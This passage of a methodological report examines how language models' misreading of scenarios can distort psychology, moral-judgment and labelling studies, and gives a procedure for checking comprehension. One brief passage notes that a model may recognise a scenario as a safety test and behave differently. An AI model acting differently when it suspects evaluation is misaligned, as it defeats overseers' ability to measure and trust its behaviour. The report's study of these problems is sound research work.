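With 200 runs of each story, this 18-point gap is about four standard errors, so an ordinary significance test would detect it. The researcher might then wrongly report that the model holds the relatives of experts to a higher standard.

Irrelevant details change the moral judgments of recent models, though not necessarily through misreading. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of vignettes in which somebody violates a moral principle such as loyalty. The models chose the worse violation in each pair, and the researchers inferred each model's ranking of the principles from these choices. Swapping the order of the vignettes in each pair changed the results in 26 of 30 sets, either by producing a different ranking or by changing where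 the choices failed to form one. In one set, it almost completely reversed Grok's ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same results for three of its six sets.

A model might favour whichever option comes first, which would be a bias in answering rather than a mistake about the stories. The models in this study also had to answer without written reasoning. But the study shows how easily averaging can hide such instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have coherent and nearly identical rankings, but these average rankings didn't match the individual sets they came from.

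Averaging over both orders can cancel a model's preference for the first option, but not a misreading caused by one of the stories. The model would make the same mistake about the story of the vet's phone call in either position.

### Rules about dogs and parrots

The value of *m* is seldom known in real experiments, so one has to ask whether misreading would produce the observed pattern. One experiment on rules comes closer than most to supplying that value. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested whether models apply a rule according to its wording, its purpose or both. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog, which violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Paula brings a squawking parrot, which violates the purpose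 but not the wording. Participants rated how far they agreed that each person broke the rule.

A model might agree that Paula broke the rule because it gives weight to the rule's purpose, or because it mistook the parrot for another dog. The rating would be the same in both cases, so researchers could mistake careless reading for a view about how law works.

The researchers ran each of four models 240 times, with 16 stories per run, which should have given 3,840 responses per model. For GPT-4o, they removed 992 responses because the model had failed an attention check and another 64 because they could find no valid rating, leaving 2,784. The 992 responses amount to 62 complete runs, or about a quarter of the total. Only three of the 118 people who completed the survey failed the same check.

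Suppose that GPT-4o mistook a third of the stories for their opposites in the runs that failed the attention check, and none in the other runs. By the rule above, keeping the failed runs would have shrunk its effects by about 17%. This is only an illustration, because neither passing nor failing an attention check proves how well a model read the stories.

Randomness may explain many of GPT-4o's failures. The researchers adjusted temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, so that each model's answers would vary about as much as people's. They set GPT-4o to 1.8, near the maximum of 2, and the other three models to 1.0 or below. At such a high temperature, a model may wrongly answer a question it would ordinarily get right.

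The models could have memorized the original vignettes, which were online before their training ended, so Nunes and colleagues also wrote a matched set that no model could have seen. In the new version of the restaurant scenario, Louis and Paula replace a blind man with a guide dog and someone with a naughty monkey. Each participant and each run of a model got either the old set or the new one.

Wording and purpose both influenced people and all four models in both sets of stories. To the researchers' surprise, wording mattered somewhat less in the new stories. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 2.78 points in the new stories and 3.08 points in the old ones, and its effect was also smaller in the new stories for all four models. Since people showed this drop too, the new stories probably differ in some way that matters to any reader. The drop was larger in the models, however,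 and the excess could be because they had memorised the old answers or misread the new stories.

Later experiments in the same study included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5. More reasoning effort made no detectable difference to how most of them applied the rules. If careless reading had caused many of their ratings, extra reasoning should have corrected some of them, so this result modestly supports the researchers' view that the models have a general grasp of rules.

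### When nobody points out what matters

The stories about the restaurant contain little besides the rule, its purpose and what the customer brings. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that writers of moral vignettes usually pick out the relevant facts for the reader in this way. They leave out details like the weather and the furniture, describe the facts that matter with words such as "steal" or "lie", and end with an explicit dilemma. The researchers call this pre-highlighting, and they tested whether models still do well without it.

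Their first experiment used 12 published vignettes. Six models and a group of ordinary people listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than people at identifying relevant features. No model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks.

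For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and embedded the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, no model did better than people at identifying relevant features, and three did worse. The percentages below, calculated from the published estimates, show how often judges would prefer the model's list of features to the human one.

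| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference from people | 45% |

For the new stories, the models' explanations and conclusions were about as good as people's. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard vignettes overestimate models' moral competence because the models don't have to work out what is relevant.

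Misreading could be part of the explanation. In a cluttered story, a model might overlook the sentence about a character's illness, and its moral judgment would then suffer for a reason unrelated to its values. But a model might also notice the illness and leave it out because it gives something else more weight. The judges compared lists of features, which can't distinguish these two cases, but asking the model whether the character was ill would.

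The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of pre-highlighting. The new stories differed from the old ones in several ways; for example, no model could have memorised them. The human answers also came from different people in each experiment. Both times, the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. Since every score is relative to the human answers, a better set in the second experiment would have lowered all the models' scores, though that alone could not explain why Claude's fell further than DeepSeek's. All six models are also now out of date.

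### A gap between German and English

A model may also read the same story differently in two languages. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023, so its results are only of historical interest. One test had seven short stories, each followed by a question about why a character said or did something. In one story, Michael doubts that his friend Amanda's marriage will last but tells her at the wedding that she will be very happy. The expected answer is that he told a white lie.

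GPT-4 earned 88% of the available points in German (the paper reports 89%, but its scores for the individual stories give 88%) and 64% in English. It scored 92% in both languages on a longer test about faux pas.

The scores for individual stories don't support a cultural explanation for the 24-point gap, in which GPT-4 adopts a German outlook when it reads German and so becomes more alert to indirect meaning. Each model answered each question ten times, for up to two points per answer, so the maximum score per question is 20.

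| Story | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, German | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretence | 10 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Threat | 15 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Irony | 20 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Dare | 7 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| White lie | 13 | 16 | 13 | 20 |
| Excuse | 10 | 17 | 11 | 20 |
| Elaborate irony | 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 |

On the first irony story, GPT-3.5 did much better in English and GPT-4 did much better in German. A cultural difference between the languages should have affected both models in the same direction. GPT-3.5's totals in the two languages were also almost identical.

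Misreading isn't clearly the cause either. Correct and complete answers got two points, correct but incomplete answers got one, and wrong answers got none. GPT-4's English scores cluster around 10 or 11, which could mean that nearly all its answers were correct but incomplete. But five complete answers and five wrong ones would also score 10, and the totals don't show which happened. Story selection may have favoured German slightly, because the team dropped some of the original 12 stories as unsuitable for a German audience. Holl-Etten and colleagues don't explain the gap.

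The same problem affects recent research on whether models have different morals in different languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) asked six leading models to rate actions such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The hypothesis was that languages carry traces of how well institutions work where people speak them, so a model might judge a bribe less harshly in the language of a country with widespread corruption.

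When the stories left the condition of the institutions unclear, the models' ratings differed more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas, but not when the stories stated it outright. Powdthavee's main prediction was that unclear stories would produce larger differences between languages than explicit ones. The result was in the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant. The differences matched the quality of countries' institutions only when Powdthavee left out Chinese.

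Differences in comprehension could produce a similar pattern. In Moskvina and colleagues' test, GPT-4o understood simple sentences far better in Spanish than in Japanese, so models may well misunderstand a moral story more often in some languages than in others. The small differences on personal dilemmas are evidence against a general comprehension problem. But a story that only hints at corruption is harder to understand than one that names it, so comprehension would also be most likely to differ between languages on the unclear stories. The ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

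### Details that models fill in

Some researchers use models in place of human participants. For example, they might vary a product's price and count how often a model playing a customer buys it. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows that changing the price can also change other things in the imagined scene.

One study used 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to double the regular price. In one test, GPT-4o mini saw a product's current price and had to fill in what it had paid for the product last time. It supplied higher past prices when the current price was higher. The same happened when it filled in the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. In a proper experiment, only the current price should change, since changing today's price can't alter what a customer paid last month.

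The model then decided whether to buy. Among 991 people in a matching survey, purchases fell as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose and then fell, so it was less likely to buy a very cheap product than a moderately priced one. It may have taken a low price as a sign that the product was about to expire. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model supplied expiry dates only when prompted and may not have considered them when deciding whether to buy.

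The text doesn't state the past price, so the model can reasonably guess that it was close to the current one, and this report doesn't count that as a misreading. But the guess affects the experiment much as a misreading would, because the two versions of the scene now differ in more than the researcher intended. In the story about Tomas, a model might assume that a man who knew about the poison also disliked the dog. Some of the 60-point effect would then come from the imagined dislike.

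Gui and Toubia explain the problem as an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is currently priced at $4" could introduce either of two questions:

P(purchase | do(price = $4)): how likely is a purchase if someone sets the price to $4?

P(purchase | price = $4): how likely is a purchase in situations where the price happens to be $4?

The answers differ because in ordinary life a shop's price varies with the type of shop, competitors' prices and much else. If a researcher uses the same prompt for both questions, no model can answer both correctly. Models learn mostly from descriptions of ordinary life, so they are likely to answer the second question when the researcher meant the first.

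Stating more details to prevent misreadings creates another problem. When the researchers specified the price of a competing product, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more. Real shoppers don't behave so mechanically, and many wouldn't have checked the other price. Adding facts about the customer, such as age or attitude to risk, improved the predictions at first, but adding more made them worse.

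Predictions improved when the prompt described the experiment, including that the price had been drawn at random from a certain range. The error fell for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. Some of the improvement may come from a change of role, since the original prompt cast the model as a customer and the new one cast it as an expert in predicting customers.

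Ambiguity can affect safety tests built on scenarios too. In one case, clarifying an instruction removed the behaviour that researchers were testing for. A model may also believe that a scenario is a test, and may then behave differently than it otherwise would.

### A large replication with models as participants

*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 154 published psychology and management experiments, all using written or illustrated scenarios, with GPT-4 in place of the participants. An effect counted as replicated if GPT-4's result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. GPT-4 replicated 76% of the main effects, such as the effect of knowledge on blame, but only 47% of the interactions, in which the size or direction of one effect depends on another factor. The final version added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and the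 three models replicated between 73% and 81% of main effects, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

Misreading might explain some of the failures. The samples were so large that a main effect shrunk to 70% of its size would usually still have been significant, so occasional mistakes wouldn't often turn a success into a failure. For that, the model would have to miss the difference between the two versions most of the time. Misreading shrinks interactions more. If a model confuses the two levels of each factor 10% of the time in either direction, a main effect shrinks to 80% of its true size and an interaction to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). But Cui and colleagues point out that interactions are also hard to replicate with people, so their lower replication rate doesn't require a special explanation.

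The team found signs that GPT-4 missed what some scenarios were meant to convey. Before each full experiment, they tested the materials in a few runs and changed the prompt if GPT-4 didn't respond as intended, which led them to change 35% of the prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4 didn't pick up that an employee was passionate about his work, so they added a sentence saying so. In another, they explained that a person who declines to give an opinion may be hiding disagreement. Main effects replicated 69% of the time in experiments with changed prompts and 80% of the time in the others. Li told the university that people also skim and miss key information, "so we highlight it".

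These changes make the overall result harder to interpret. One reason the researchers changed prompts was that the averages for the different conditions weren't in the same order as in the original study. They say they didn't intend to steer GPT-4 towards a particular result, but a prompt revised until the order looked right is more likely to replicate the original result. Some changes also went well beyond clarifying the story. In one experiment, they told GPT-4 that its answers should reflect common gender stereotypes.

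GPT-4's effects were on average 1.43 times as large as those in the original studies. GPT-4's misreadings can't easily explain this, because confusing the two versions would have made its effects smaller. Misreadings by the human participants could contribute. If they had confused the two versions 15% of the time in each direction, their effects would have shrunk to 70% of their true size, and a model that shared their values and read perfectly would have shown effects 1.43 times as large as theirs. This matches the measured figure only because of the numbers chosen for the example, and there is a simpler explanation.

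The team measured effects as correlations, which depend on how much the answers vary within each group. In Nunes and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the same story had a standard deviation of 1.16 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o. The same half-point difference in average ratings between two groups of equal size would therefore give a correlation of about 0.21 for people and 0.40 for the model. GPT-4's answers were also very uniform in the replication. Its estimates had narrower margins of error than the human ones for 97% of the effects, partly because the team used samples 1.5 times as large.

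The same uniformity helps explain why GPT-4 produced a significant main effect in 72% of the cases where the original study had found none (the range for all three models was 68% to 83%). When answers hardly vary, even a tiny difference between two stories becomes significant. Some differences may be real effects that the human studies were too noisy to detect. Others may come from an irrelevant detail that the model misread, like the vet's phone call, and a significance test doesn't distinguish between the two.

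*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses 63 of the team's studies to train a new model. Models can also forecast the outcome of an experiment instead of acting as participants. Bickley, an economist, describes a study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which models such as GPT-4 predicted many results surprisingly well. Gui and Toubia cite a similar project covering 70 American studies, in which predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85 but GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A model that forecasts a result doesn't have to answer as each participant would, but it still has to understand the experiment's materials.

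In Cui and colleagues' replication, effects involving race or ethnicity were much less likely than others to replicate. The researchers think training had made GPT-4 reluctant to give answers that might seem prejudiced. This is plausible, but a model that never noticed a job candidate's name would also treat all candidates alike. In one experiment, the team used a single instruction to tell GPT-4 to focus on the candidate's name and ethnicity and to consider racial stereotypes, so a change in its answers could have come from either request. A question about the candidate's name would have shown whether GPT-4 had noticed it.

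## What happens when a model reads on behalf of a researcher or a participant?

The experiments described so far tested models, but people also use models to read for them. Researchers use models to label thousands of texts or score written answers, and some participants in online studies paste the questions into a chatbot and submit what it writes. In both cases, a model's misreading can lead researchers to a false conclusion about people.

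### Random errors and errors that depend on the text

Suppose that 1,000 people over 60 and 1,000 people under 30 each describe a recent quarrel, and a model labels each account by whether the writer apologised. In each group, 30% apologised. One model mislabels 10% of the accounts at random. Another labels all the younger writers' accounts correctly but misses a third of the older writers' apologies, because they are worded like "I brought her tea and told her she'd been right" and don't include the word "sorry".

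| Labeller | Labels correct | Apologies, over 60 | Apologies, under 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Random errors | 90% | 34% | 34% | 0 points |
| Errors that depend on the text | 95% | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The labeller with fewer errors produces the false finding. The 10-point gap is about five standard errors, so a significance test would easily detect it. Random errors do less harm, but they shrink real differences, much as confusing two versions of a story does. The labeller with random errors would reduce a 20-point difference to 16 points.

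The same problem affects scores. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a model scores one group half a point too high and the other half a point too low. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is correct, but the difference between the groups is off by a full point.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Eddie Yang and Dashun Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to study a drug's side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the paper's scale. A labeller that got 15% of the records wrong at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A labeller that was about 94% accurate, but missed the side effect mainly in patients who took the drug, gave an estimate of 0.37. Another was about as accurate but missed the side effect mainly in patients who did not take the drug, and gave an estimate of 1.43.

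In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied how language models labeled interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. Simpler programs that the researchers trained on careful human labels made fewer errors and were less biased.

Yang and Wang also had eight models rescore essays from a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils. The human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight sets of model scores showed a benefit, so a researcher asking only whether the programme worked would have reached the same conclusion. Random errors might explain part of the shortfall, but if they explained all of it, the model that agreed best with the graders should have given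 the largest effect. GPT-OSS-120B agreed best, with a correlation of 0.73, but Gemma 3 27B gave the largest effect with a correlation of 0.65.

In their other re-analysis, the direction of the result depended on the model. The original study had found that Russian state television linked the country's officials with good economic news more than with bad. Two of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the opposite result. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on half the news items. Whether a report credits officials is often a matter of interpretation, so many of these disagreements may not be misreadings.

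### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. A hypothesis might be, for example, that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The team ran every test with human labels and again with each model's labels, and treated the human result as correct.

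| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found the opposite difference | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference, so it is half the sum of the rows above it. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, and Llama 3.2 1B had the highest. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

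These errors sometimes occurred even when the labels were accurate. In one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. The risk was no lower for tasks on which human labellers agreed with one another.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If a result is barely statistically significant with human labels and just misses significance with a model's, it counts as an error even if the two estimates are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, though they also occurred far from it. Some differences found only with the models' labels may also have been real. The models are now old, and the team limited each answer to 20 tokens, too few for written reasoning, so we can't infer from the 31% how often a model from late 2026 would mislead a researcher.

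### Which remedies worked

Better prompts made little difference. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Using 1,000 human labels and none from the model worked best on average, cutting the overall risk to about 20%.

Researchers can also use human labels to correct a model's errors. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two ways to do this, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In the quarrel example, a person would label a random sample of accounts from each group. If the person's rate of apologies for the older writers was 10 percentage points higher than the model's on the same accounts, the researcher would add 10 points to the model's overall 20% and get the true figure of 30%. The sample has to be random, or the researcher has to at least know how likely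 each text was to be chosen.

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate of false differences to the usual 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But a correction estimated from a small sample is uncertain, so these methods missed more of the real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than a simple mixture of human and model labels did. That mixture, however, found false differences 30% to 38% of the time.

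None of this stops a researcher from trying several models and reporting the most convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publicly commit to a model, prompt and settings before the analysis, and report every combination they try. A researcher could still try out a model privately before committing to it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can try it in advance.

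### Labels that are true but not in the text

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but one made an error that ordinary checks would miss. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone, or answer that they couldn't tell.

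All three models followed the text every time it contradicted the famous person's real biography. This is much better than most models did on the altered riddles, perhaps because these texts stated the facts plainly and the models were instructed to use nothing else. But some texts gave no relevant facts and mentioned only that the person had joined a choir. For these texts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the famous name than when it used an invented one. Offering a bonus for specific answers made these unsupported labels more common.

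These labels are errors even though they don't contradict the text, because the task was to report only what the text supports. The errors also depend on the text, because they affect only people with famous names. Of these labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so a researcher who checked them against an encyclopedia would approve them. Hiding the names removed the problem, and so did a one-sentence warning that the person might share a name with a celebrity.

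### What agreement with a human coder guarantees

Researchers often justify a model's labels by showing that they match a human coder's labels on a sample of texts. High agreement means that the model usually labels similar texts as the coder would. The remaining errors may still be systematic, as they are for the 95% accurate labeller in the quarrel example. The coder may also be wrong. A coder who recognised a celebrity's name might well make the same mistake as GPT-5.6 Luna.

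Agreement can also be high by chance. If 90% of the accounts contain no apology, a model that always answers "no apology" will agree with a perfect coder 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For this model, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement with a person, because models can share errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with human raters on 50 answers to medical questions. The human raters approved 52%, 54% and 70% of the answers. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and combining the models' verdicts didn't improve their validity. Because the human raters differed so much, it's hard to say what the right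 pass rate was.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) concludes that three model judges ranked legal analyses consistently with one another but not with people, since their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). But the human raters gave almost everything top marks, and even an excellent judge's scores can't correlate strongly with scores that hardly vary. Claude's weak agreement with the fiction writers is better evidence that model judges differ from people, because the writers were rating summaries of their own stories.

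### When participants let a model answer

Researchers often recruit people online to provide the human baseline for a test. If some participants use a language model to answer, the baseline is partly the model's score.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for model-written answers in a survey about drones and privacy, which 250 people took in July and August 2025. They suspected model use when a participant copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. As a comprehension check, participants read a short paragraph explaining that "data aggregation" means combining information from different times and places, and then had to choose the right description from four options. Of the suspected model users, 67.4% chose correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others.

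Xu and Malkin gave the question to ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, and all three answered it correctly, which suggests that the models did not misread the paragraph. The signs of model use came mostly from the open questions, so nobody knows whether a person or a model answered the multiple-choice one. Xu and Malkin think some people had a model write their long answers and then clicked through the other questions without paying attention. If so, these participants would have done better on the multiple-choice question by giving it to the model too.

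The two groups also came mostly from different recruitment platforms. The published percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected model users came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Mechanical Turk had problems with careless and fraudulent answers long before chatbots, so the gap may have as much to do with the platform as with model use. There is also no independent record of who used a model.

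Because a model can pass a comprehension check for a participant, a pass doesn't show that the participant read the text. A failure is still a sign of carelessness, whether the answers came from the participant or a model.

### Altered stories as a trap

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, suggest using models' misreadings to detect them in online studies. One check is Ullman's false-belief story with transparent containers. Three models they tried ignored the transparency and gave the answer that would be right if the containers were opaque. Another check alters a well-known optical illusion in which two equal lines look different in length, so that the lines really do differ. The models answered that the lines were the same.

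Rilla and colleagues warn that such checks are "moving targets", because developers keep improving the models. They note that current models can already pass tests that two psychologists proposed for this purpose in 2024. The transparent-container check is also becoming less useful, since GPT-5 and other reasoning models have handled a transparent shoebox correctly.

People fail these checks too, so Rilla and colleagues recommend treating a wrong answer as a reason for suspicion, not as grounds for exclusion. Models gave the trick answer to 49.7% of the altered riddles, and people gave it to 11.6%. If 8% of 1,000 participants used a model, the share Xu and Malkin suspected in their basic survey on Prolific, one riddle would flag about 40 of the 80 model users and about 107 of the 920 honest participants. On Mechanical Turk, where they suspected 84% of participants of using a model, about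 96% of those flagged would be model users. A participant who used Gemini 3.1 Pro would be hard to catch on either platform, because that model solved more of the altered riddles than people did.

Asking survey respondents whether they used AI identifies some AI agents but not people who copy answers from a model. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had AI agents that can operate a web browser take the survey. Claude's agent reported using AI in 34 of the 35 surveys it completed, and Perplexity's did so in 27 of 28. None of the 150 human participants on Prolific reported using it, including five whose copying and pasting had made the researchers suspicious.

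## How can an experimenter check that a model has read the scenario?

An experimenter can rarely tell from a rating that a model has misread the scenario, so they have to test comprehension directly. This is easier with models than with people, because the experimenter can give a model the same scenario hundreds of times, starting fresh and asking a different question each time. The procedure below uses the example of an invented experiment on whether a model blames people less for neglecting a job if someone else has offered to take it over.

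> Paul grows tomatoes and roses. When he went away in July, Ines agreed to water the tomatoes. A week later she read a note from his sister: "I'm back in town, so I'll water the tomatoes from tomorrow." That evening the sister broke her leg, but Ines did not hear about it. Ines never went back, nobody else watered the tomatoes, and they died.

In the other version, the sister offers to water the roses, so Ines has no excuse. The model rates how much Ines is to blame, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). If it overlooks the word "roses", it will give similar ratings to both versions, and the experimenter may conclude that excuses don't affect its judgments of blame.

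### Writing the texts

The story should be new, so that the model can't answer from memory or mistake it for a famous one. For their first experiment, Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories about rules, but the stories were online before they ran the second, so they could no longer rule out memorisation. It is safer to keep the texts offline until testing is over.

The two versions are a matched pair, differing in only one word, but even an edit that small can change more than one fact. The sister breaks her leg so that she has a good reason for not keeping her promise in the first version. Without that reason, the model might blame Ines less because it could blame the sister instead.

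The word itself could also have an effect, for example if the model is harsher whenever someone mentions roses at that point in a story. In their stories about mislabelled containers, Pi and colleagues guarded against this by swapping the food inside with the food on the label. The same swap here gives four texts.

| Ines agrees to water | The sister offers to water | Does Ines have an excuse? |
|---|---|---|
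| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | Yes |
| Tomatoes | Roses | No |
| Roses | Roses | Yes |
| Roses | Tomatoes | No |

Each offer now appears once with an excuse and once without, so a reaction to the word alone can't produce the effect.

Each text also needs several wordings, because a result from a single wording may be an accident. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) collects examples, including moral judgments that changed dramatically when "Case 1" became "(A)". It also cites a false-belief story on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it, though that edit, like Ullman's with the cat, changed the facts of the story and not just its wording.

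The experimenter should therefore check that every rewording keeps the facts. "That was her last visit" can replace "Ines never went back", but changing the offer to water the roses to "I'll look after the garden" would extend it to the tomatoes. The experimenter should also vary the rating scale. In their second experiment, Nunes and colleagues reversed it in some runs, so that 7 meant strong disagreement instead of strong agreement. The rule's wording and purpose still influenced the models' ratings, so a bias toward high numbers couldn't explain the results.

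### Asking about the facts

The experimenter should ask about every detail on which the result depends. These are the questions for the two texts in which Ines agrees to water the tomatoes:

| Question | Sister offers to water the tomatoes | Sister offers to water the roses |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants did Ines agree to water? | Tomatoes | Tomatoes |
| Which plants did the sister offer to water? | Tomatoes | Roses |
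| Had anyone told Ines that they would take over her job? | Yes | No |
| Did Ines know about the broken leg? | No | No |
| Who watered the tomatoes after Ines stopped? | Nobody | Nobody |

The second and third questions matter most, because their answers differ between the versions. The experimenter can also ask whether Ines *believed* that someone would water the tomatoes, since the experiment is about her excuse, but should record the answer without scoring it. The text doesn't settle this in the roses version, where she may have assumed that the sister would water everything.

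In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) used such questions to find and fix a problem with their prompt. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The choices alone can't reveal a misunderstanding, because a player who understands the game could make any sequence of choices. In separate games, the researchers asked about the rules, past moves and current totals after every round. Llama 2 did badly on the totals at first because it had to add up the points itself. The researchers added the totals to the prompt, and in the final version the models answered most kinds of question with 80% to 100% accuracy.

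Fontana and colleagues revised their prompt until the models answered questions about the facts correctly. This is safer than revising it until the main result looks right, because correct answers about the facts don't favour any particular result. Cui and colleagues partly relied on the main result when they revised prompts for their large replication.

A model can pass a factual check and still not use the fact. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (added in a later version of the paper) were all over 95% accurate on whether characters like Mary knew about the problem. But they were at least 30 percentage points less accurate at predicting what the character would do, such as whether Mary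 would pay for the crisps or report the mould.

The experimenter can add a similar question about Ines. Suppose Paul phones her two days after the note and asks who is watering the tomatoes. A model that takes the offer into account should predict that she will name his sister in the first version but not in the second. If the model predicts this correctly and still blames Ines equally in both versions, it probably does give her excuse little weight.

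### How many tries are enough?

A model may misread a text only occasionally, so each question needs repeated tries in separate conversations. If the model answers wrongly with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

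The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. They credit it to a statistician named Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30, though the approximation is already close at 30.

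| Tries without an error | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single error in 30 tries raises the limit to about 15%.

These limits apply only to the item tested, with the same model, prompt and settings. A model might always understand one wording of the sister's note and always misunderstand another, and repeating the first wording would never reveal this. To learn about a type of story, the experimenter needs to test many stories of that type. If the model answered correctly once on each of thirty independently written stories, the results would support a 10% limit for other stories written in the same way.

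Combining wordings and repetitions can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 20 wordings and 15 tries of each, an experimenter has 300 answers. But if the model always answers a given wording the same way, only 20 results are independent, and the limit is about 14%, not 1%. Lin warns against treating such related answers as independent.

Some models' answers hardly vary when a question is repeated. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) found that a small Qwen3 model's yes-or-no answers were almost certain in 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Several of the study's results also depended on which label stood for "yes". For a model like this, rewording the question or changing the labels is more informative than asking again. Temperature also affects how much answers vary. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable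 word, so Pi and colleagues set it to 1 to estimate how often the model would go wrong.

The experimenter should then report accuracy on each factual question separately for each version of the story. If the model identifies the sister's offer correctly in 98% of runs with an excuse and 80% of runs without one, an average of 89% wouldn't show that most of the errors are in the version without an excuse. Errors in only one version can create a false effect, as in the story of the vet's phone call. Lin also recommends publishing the exact prompts, raw answers, settings, model version and dates, because companies sometimes change a model without announcing it.

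### Before, after or in a separate conversation?

Factual questions may change the rating if they come before it. The model can infer from a question about the sister's offer that the offer matters. Its answer also becomes part of the text that the rating depends on.

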